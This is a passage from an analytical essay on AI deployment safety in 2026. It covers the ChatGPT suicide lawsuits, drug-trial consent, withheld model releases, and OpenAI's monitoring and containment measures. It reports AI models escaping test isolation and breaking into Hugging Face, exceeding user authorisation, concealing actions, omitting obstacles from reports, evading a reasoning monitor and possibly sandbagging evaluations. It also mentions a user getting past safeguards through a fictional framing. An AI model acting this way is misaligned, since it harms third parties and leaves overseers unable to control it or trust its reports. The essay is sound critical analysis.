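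*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT lawsuits allege, among other things, a rushed launch without adequate safety testing. The model at issue is GPT-4o, and OpenAI had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Another month of those tests would not necessarily have shown how the model treats a suicidal teenager over months of conversation. The more relevant failure would be not testing for that kind of harm.

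Orlins gives further details from the complaint in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, though her account is partisan, since she is a public defender who supports regulation. The parents say that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued. If this is correct, the danger showed up in use while there was still time to help, but nobody acted on it. Learning from deployment requires a person or a safeguard to respond to the signal, and in this case there were a few months in which to do so.

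Orlins also writes that in February 2025 OpenAI dropped self-harm from its list of content ChatGPT was not allowed to engage with. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April. The timing suggests a link, but it does not establish that the change caused the increase.

OpenAI denies causing Adam's death. Thubron reports that, according to OpenAI, Adam broke terms of service that forbid users to seek advice about suicide, and he told ChatGPT that he first had suicidal thoughts at 11. OpenAI says the complaint quotes his conversations selectively, and that he also described asking people close to him for help and being ignored. Orlins reports that OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards by saying he was creating a fictional character. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that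 OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to work.

The company attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The wording may not mean much, since lawyers often list alternative defences, but it is hard to reconcile with the case for iterative deployment. OpenAI has long argued that it must release models because nobody can predict how people will use them. A company that expects unpredictable use has a reason to prepare for it, and can less easily blame the user for it. Gretchen Krueger, formerly of OpenAI, says some of the later harm was foreseen.

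Thubron reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, though it relaxed some mental health restrictions a month later. Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI* reports that the company also introduced parental controls and, in May 2026, a way for ChatGPT to contact another person if a user reports suicidal intentions. Some of these features need the user's prior consent and are available only to adults.

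Families have also sued over deaths that occurred after the Raines filed their lawsuit. Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2025. His mother claims that ChatGPT romanticised death and fostered dependence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. OpenAI called the death very tragic and said it had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His parents say that 23 days earlier he asked ChatGPT about ending his life and that it alerted nobody, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

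If the families are right, OpenAI's corrections were too slow or too weak. But these are allegations about individual deaths, and ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide even if it had no effect on them. Researchers would need to compare rates of harm before and after the changes to find out whether they worked.

No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes all 12 as wrongful-death suits, but some concern people who survived. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion covering eight of the cases, five of which involve the deaths of people aged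 16 to 48.

Plaintiffs were still adding cases in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the coordinated proceeding. On the same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately, following Florida's suit in June. They accuse it of claiming that its products were safe while testing them too little between releases.

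Iowa also brings a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states cite the incident, reported by METR, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Tests themselves can therefore cause harm, so keeping a model from the public is not enough to make it safe.

### Drug trials and consent

Critics often ask why an AI company may release a product it is still studying when a drug company may not. Drug developers also learn from use, but under rules that separate this learning from ordinary sale.

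| | Drug trial | Public release of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | Usually tens, then hundreds, then thousands | Potentially hundreds of millions at once |
| Agreement | Consent after an explanation of the known risks | Terms of service, sometimes with warnings |
| Who can stop it | The company, regulators and independent reviewers | Mainly the developer |
| What people use | A specified drug and dose for a specified condition | A general system that the developer keeps changing |
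| Who bears the risk | Mostly the participants | Users and other people |

The comparison holds best on the limits of testing. A drug trial, like a simulation, can miss rare failures. If none of 3,000 participants has a particular side effect, it could still affect up to about one in 1,000 people. Rarer effects may appear only after millions of people take the drug, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval, but they still require trials first. Medicine combines testing with learning from use, as does the weak form of iterative deployment.

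AI tools also benefit from a trial in realistic conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) that seemed accurate when its developer tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer during testing. A small trial alongside normal care could reveal such a fault without anyone relying on the program.

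The closest medical equivalent to the strong form is accelerated approval, under which American regulators allow some drugs for serious illnesses onto the market on early evidence and normally require further trials. But the regulator makes that decision, and it lets the company sell the drug because patients urgently need treatment, not just to find out whether the drug is safe.

Some differences between drugs and AI models favour developers in this comparison. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer may replace its model before a trial of several years ends. A chatbot also has no single purpose or dose, so researchers cannot measure one outcome and declare the chatbot safe. These are good reasons not to copy drug trials exactly, but shorter studies are possible. OpenAI ran a month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which is short enough to finish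 while a model is still in use. GPT-4o, for example, was available for more than a year before GPT-5 replaced it as the default.

The difference in consent is harder to excuse. Participants in a trial know that they are in one, learn the known risks and can leave. ChatGPT's users accept terms of service, and OpenAI relies on those terms in its answer to the Raines, but accepting them is not the same as agreeing to an experiment. Early users of GPT-4o could not even read its system card. OpenAI came closer to informed consent with ChatGPT agent, whose users had the test results and a warning from the first day.

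Even good warnings would not be enough for children. According to Orlins, OpenAI points out that Adam was under 18 and used ChatGPT without his parents' consent. In a drug trial, researchers would normally have to obtain that consent before enrolling him. The Habib family wants the court to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified that it is safe, which would bring the rules closer to those for medicines.

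Consent also cannot protect people who never use the product. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Lawyers for the two estates claim that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside hers, without deciding whether the claims were true. Tiru Chabba died in a shooting at Florida State University, and his widow has also sued over the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

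If OpenAI is right that it could not have known, warnings and consent forms cannot remove the limits of monitoring users. Van de Poel's conditions for experiments on society, which include protecting those exposed, are more useful here than individual consent. For an existential risk, everyone would be a subject of the experiment, and no company could get everyone's consent.

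## Releases that developers delayed, limited or cancelled

Developers sometimes decide that a model is too risky to release on their usual terms. A delay costs a company revenue, so these decisions are better evidence of what it believes than its essays on safety. The evidence is imperfect, because calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises what it can do.

### Weights that nobody can recall

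In July 2025, Altman postponed an open-weight model that OpenAI had planned to publish that month. He wanted more time for safety tests because OpenAI could not take the weights back once people had downloaded them. OpenAI can quickly change ChatGPT, as it did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but it could apply what it learned from misuse of an open-weight model only to its next model.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further and remove its refusals, so OpenAI had to test what other people could turn its model into. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes to see whether a malicious actor could raise it to the High level in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. That spring, OpenAI had reportedly run this kind of test only on older models.

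OpenAI invited outside assessors to review its methods and results, but not to repeat the experiments, which needed equipment and skills that few organisations outside the big AI companies have. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change how it fine-tuned the model. OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting other recommendations. The company's paper on the tests, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, concluded that even the misused version stayed below High. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in August.

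In this case OpenAI simulated misuse before the release instead of learning from real misuse afterwards. The result depends on how strong OpenAI's simulated attack was, and somebody may later find a stronger one. But waiting for real attackers would have been worse, since OpenAI could not have stopped them or even seen most of what they did.

### Cyber capabilities for approved users

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to approved organisations rather than releasing it to the public, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Anthropic feared that attackers would use the model's skill at finding software flaws, which is just as useful to the people who fix them.

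A staged release usually gives the developer time to correct the model, but the delay in releasing Mythos Preview also gave other people time to fix their software. OpenAI has cited society's need to adapt as a reason to release models in steps. For Mythos Preview, the same need was a reason to keep the model from the public, because defenders could adapt only if they had it before attackers did. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* now makes a similar case, describing a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour those protecting systems. It calls for them to fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available.

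Anthropic could still learn from how the approved organisations used Mythos Preview. It would learn little about how criminals might use the model, but giving them access to find out would have been hard to justify.

After judging GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI released it in stages from September 2026 and limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group of approved users. OpenAI could therefore learn from public use how Astra handled ordinary work, while relying on vetted users to learn how it handled dangerous work. This is a sensible response to harms that a single user could cause, because releasing a model to a small random group gives little protection against them.

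But everyone is using much the same model, so the division works only if the public version reliably refuses forbidden requests. The next models had become easier to trick into answering them, according to an OpenAI system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI adjusted the refusals before the launch and planned to offer the version with fewer cyber refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group. Mowshowitz thought the adjustment dealt with only part of the problem.

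### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. This time the company was worried about how the model would act for users who meant no harm. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model also fell short in reporting its work to users. ITPro cites reports that it was more deceptive than earlier versions and did not tell people about some of its actions.

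Jain described a trade-off in reducing what OpenAI calls laziness, an agent's tendency to give up at the first obstacle. A lazy agent is harmless but not much use, while a persistent one gets more done but may go beyond what its user allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors, so OpenAI was holding back a model that had improved in a way its customers wanted.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent despite a known weakness and relied partly on warnings to users. Warnings would have been less useful with GPT-6.1 Astra, because users cannot correct an agent that conceals what it has done. OpenAI also did not need the public to discover the problem with Astra, which makes the case a good counterexample to Altman's claim that developers can deal with AI's risks only by releasing products.

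OpenAI withheld only one model in the 6.1 generation. Its *Safety* page lists an October system card for another 6.1 model, called Terra. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, and that the two companies are competing hard for business customers.

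GPT-6.2 Astra was not clearly better than GPT-6.1 Astra on the faults that had kept the earlier model from release. The system card that Mowshowitz quotes says that GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This resembles the second fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. Because the comparison is with GPT-6, GPT-6.2 could be less honest than that released model and still be much more honest than the withheld one. Jain's statement gave no figure for the bar, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new model met it or OpenAI lowered it.

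The test results are also harder to trust than before, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. Mowshowitz suspects that it recognised some biology tests and did worse on them as a result, deliberately or not. OpenAI's own high-level biology tests showed a slight decline, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The tests differ in other ways, so the disagreement does not prove that the model was holding back.

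### Harm before any release: the Hugging Face incident

In all these cases the company tried to prevent harm by controlling who could use a model. The July 2026 incident, however, began while OpenAI was still testing its models. The company had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI says nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

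The difficulty is partly inherent in testing for the worst a model can do, because testers have to remove some of its normal restraints and so may be running a more dangerous version than any customer will ever use. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of the test, and it could not have protected itself by avoiding OpenAI's products.

ITPro lists other incidents that OpenAI has admitted, including a breach of an Australian health statistics site and a leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. It says that most of the incidents came from internal evaluations, not from customers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, counts 80 incidents that he alleges show a "loss of control", according to ITPro's article on the outside assessors. Those incidents may vary greatly in severity. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations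 during tests, according to CBS News.

Decision models usually leave this danger out. The invented example of a developer choosing between early release and a period of testing assumed that the tests themselves did no harm. Suppose instead that a dangerous model has a one in four chance of doing its full harm H during the tests, after which the developer abandons it. The overall chance of harm is then 4%:

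- 2.5% from the tests (10% × 25%)
- 1.5% from a dangerous model that causes no harm in the tests, passes them and does its harm after release (10% × 75% × 20%)

Testing first is now worth 9.15 − 0.04H, down from 9.2 − 0.02H. It is the best choice only when H is between about 164 and 229, compared with 122.5 and 460 when the tests are properly contained and so harmless. Poorly contained tests therefore make early release the best choice for harms between 122.5 and about 164, and not running the model at all the best choice for harms between about 229 and 460.

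Delaying public release still prevents some kinds of harm, such as criminals using the model or teenagers coming to depend on it. But it doesn't prevent harm from a model that misbehaves while engineers are testing it or employees are using it. Some of that risk may grow, because employees can give a model access to things that customers cannot. The Chinese technology site ITHome mentions the company's code, internal messages and infrastructure in its summary of OpenAI's November policy.

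Releasing a model that is dangerous to test would expose the public without removing the risk inside the company, which would go on testing the model and using it for its own work. A developer instead needs safeguards before it runs a dangerous test, and someone to check those safeguards without waiting for a launch. METR has tried one way of doing this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release anything, though the companies decided which confidential information it could publish.

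### OpenAI's rules for its own models

In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It acknowledged that more capable models are also riskier to develop and test inside the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, they stop the process that caused it. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

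To see whether the new monitoring would have helped in July, OpenAI tested it on a replay of the records from the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have been ample time to stop them. But the replay was an easy test, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it built the system.

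On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training found a way to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. The isolation had failed before, but this time people found out while training was still running. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome. It has since built a system called Control Room that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

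A week after that incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

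On 18 November, OpenAI brought these measures together in its policy of safety reviews between research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, and it no longer connects its frontier training environments to the live internet. Before and during internal use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. For public release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. OpenAI admits that asking for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training slows its releases, but thinks the added confidence is worth the delay.

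### Embedded assessors

Outsiders cannot check much of this themselves, and OpenAI has responded by offering some of them access. In September, after Anthropic had promised to admit independent evaluators, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". The agreements announced on 16 November are narrower than that pledge, as Mowshowitz shows by quoting their terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
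|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed; a second study of monitoring not yet settled |
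| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only internally |

These are useful studies, and METR may find failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. The publication terms also seem better than OpenAI's earlier ones. Sample contracts that OpenAI published in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI can now ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

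Apollo still has far less access than an employee. It may talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These rules would give an employee good reason to hesitate before telling an assessor about a shortened test.

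Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The three are in a dispute with OpenAI, which had accused them of improperly sharing information while working with outsiders, but the published terms support their main point.

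OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. That is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but Altman did not describe his pledge as a distant goal.

Mowshowitz's more important criticism is that none of the four studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, so they will not show outsiders whether the company finishes its planned tests before a launch. The nearest thing is a second study by Transluce, which both sides intend to carry out over about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

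### Conditions on learning from use

Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI would grow more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and the rules of autumn 2026 partly carry out that promise. The rules still allow iterative deployment. OpenAI used the term for the limited internal trial of its long-running model, and it released GPT-6 Astra to the public even though the model reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to reach its High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

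OpenAI now wants to know more before it proceeds. Brundage complained in 2025 that the company expected anyone with a concern to prove that danger was imminent. A safety case would reverse this by requiring the developer to show that the system is safe enough. A company that wants such evidence before it continues training a model cannot consistently treat public use as a substitute for evidence before release. This makes the strong form of the argument hard to defend, at least for frontier models. But OpenAI has so far described safety cases as a goal, and its own leaders still decide when the evidence is good enough.

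OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further on 22 November and proposed a limit on development itself. Under his proposal, described in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, companies would agree not to exceed a set level of capability until they reached a specified safety milestone. One measure would be log-perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text, so lower scores are better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. Scores would be hard to compare between companies because they train on different data and divide text differently.

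The same figures cast some doubt on OpenAI's belief that each system is a good guide to the next. The score fell gradually, but models that scored below 0.80 made sharp jumps in cybersecurity and mathematics. A company could therefore take a modest step by this measure and still have learned little from its previous release about the new model's dangers.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping future frontier models inside the companies or stopping the training of more advanced ones. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, who said that the newest unreleased models were harder to control in internal tests. Neither company has announced such a decision for its whole next generation of models. If the models stayed in-house, developers could not learn from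 public use, and the public would lose the chance to see what AI can do and adapt. Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a system in-house does not eliminate the risks.
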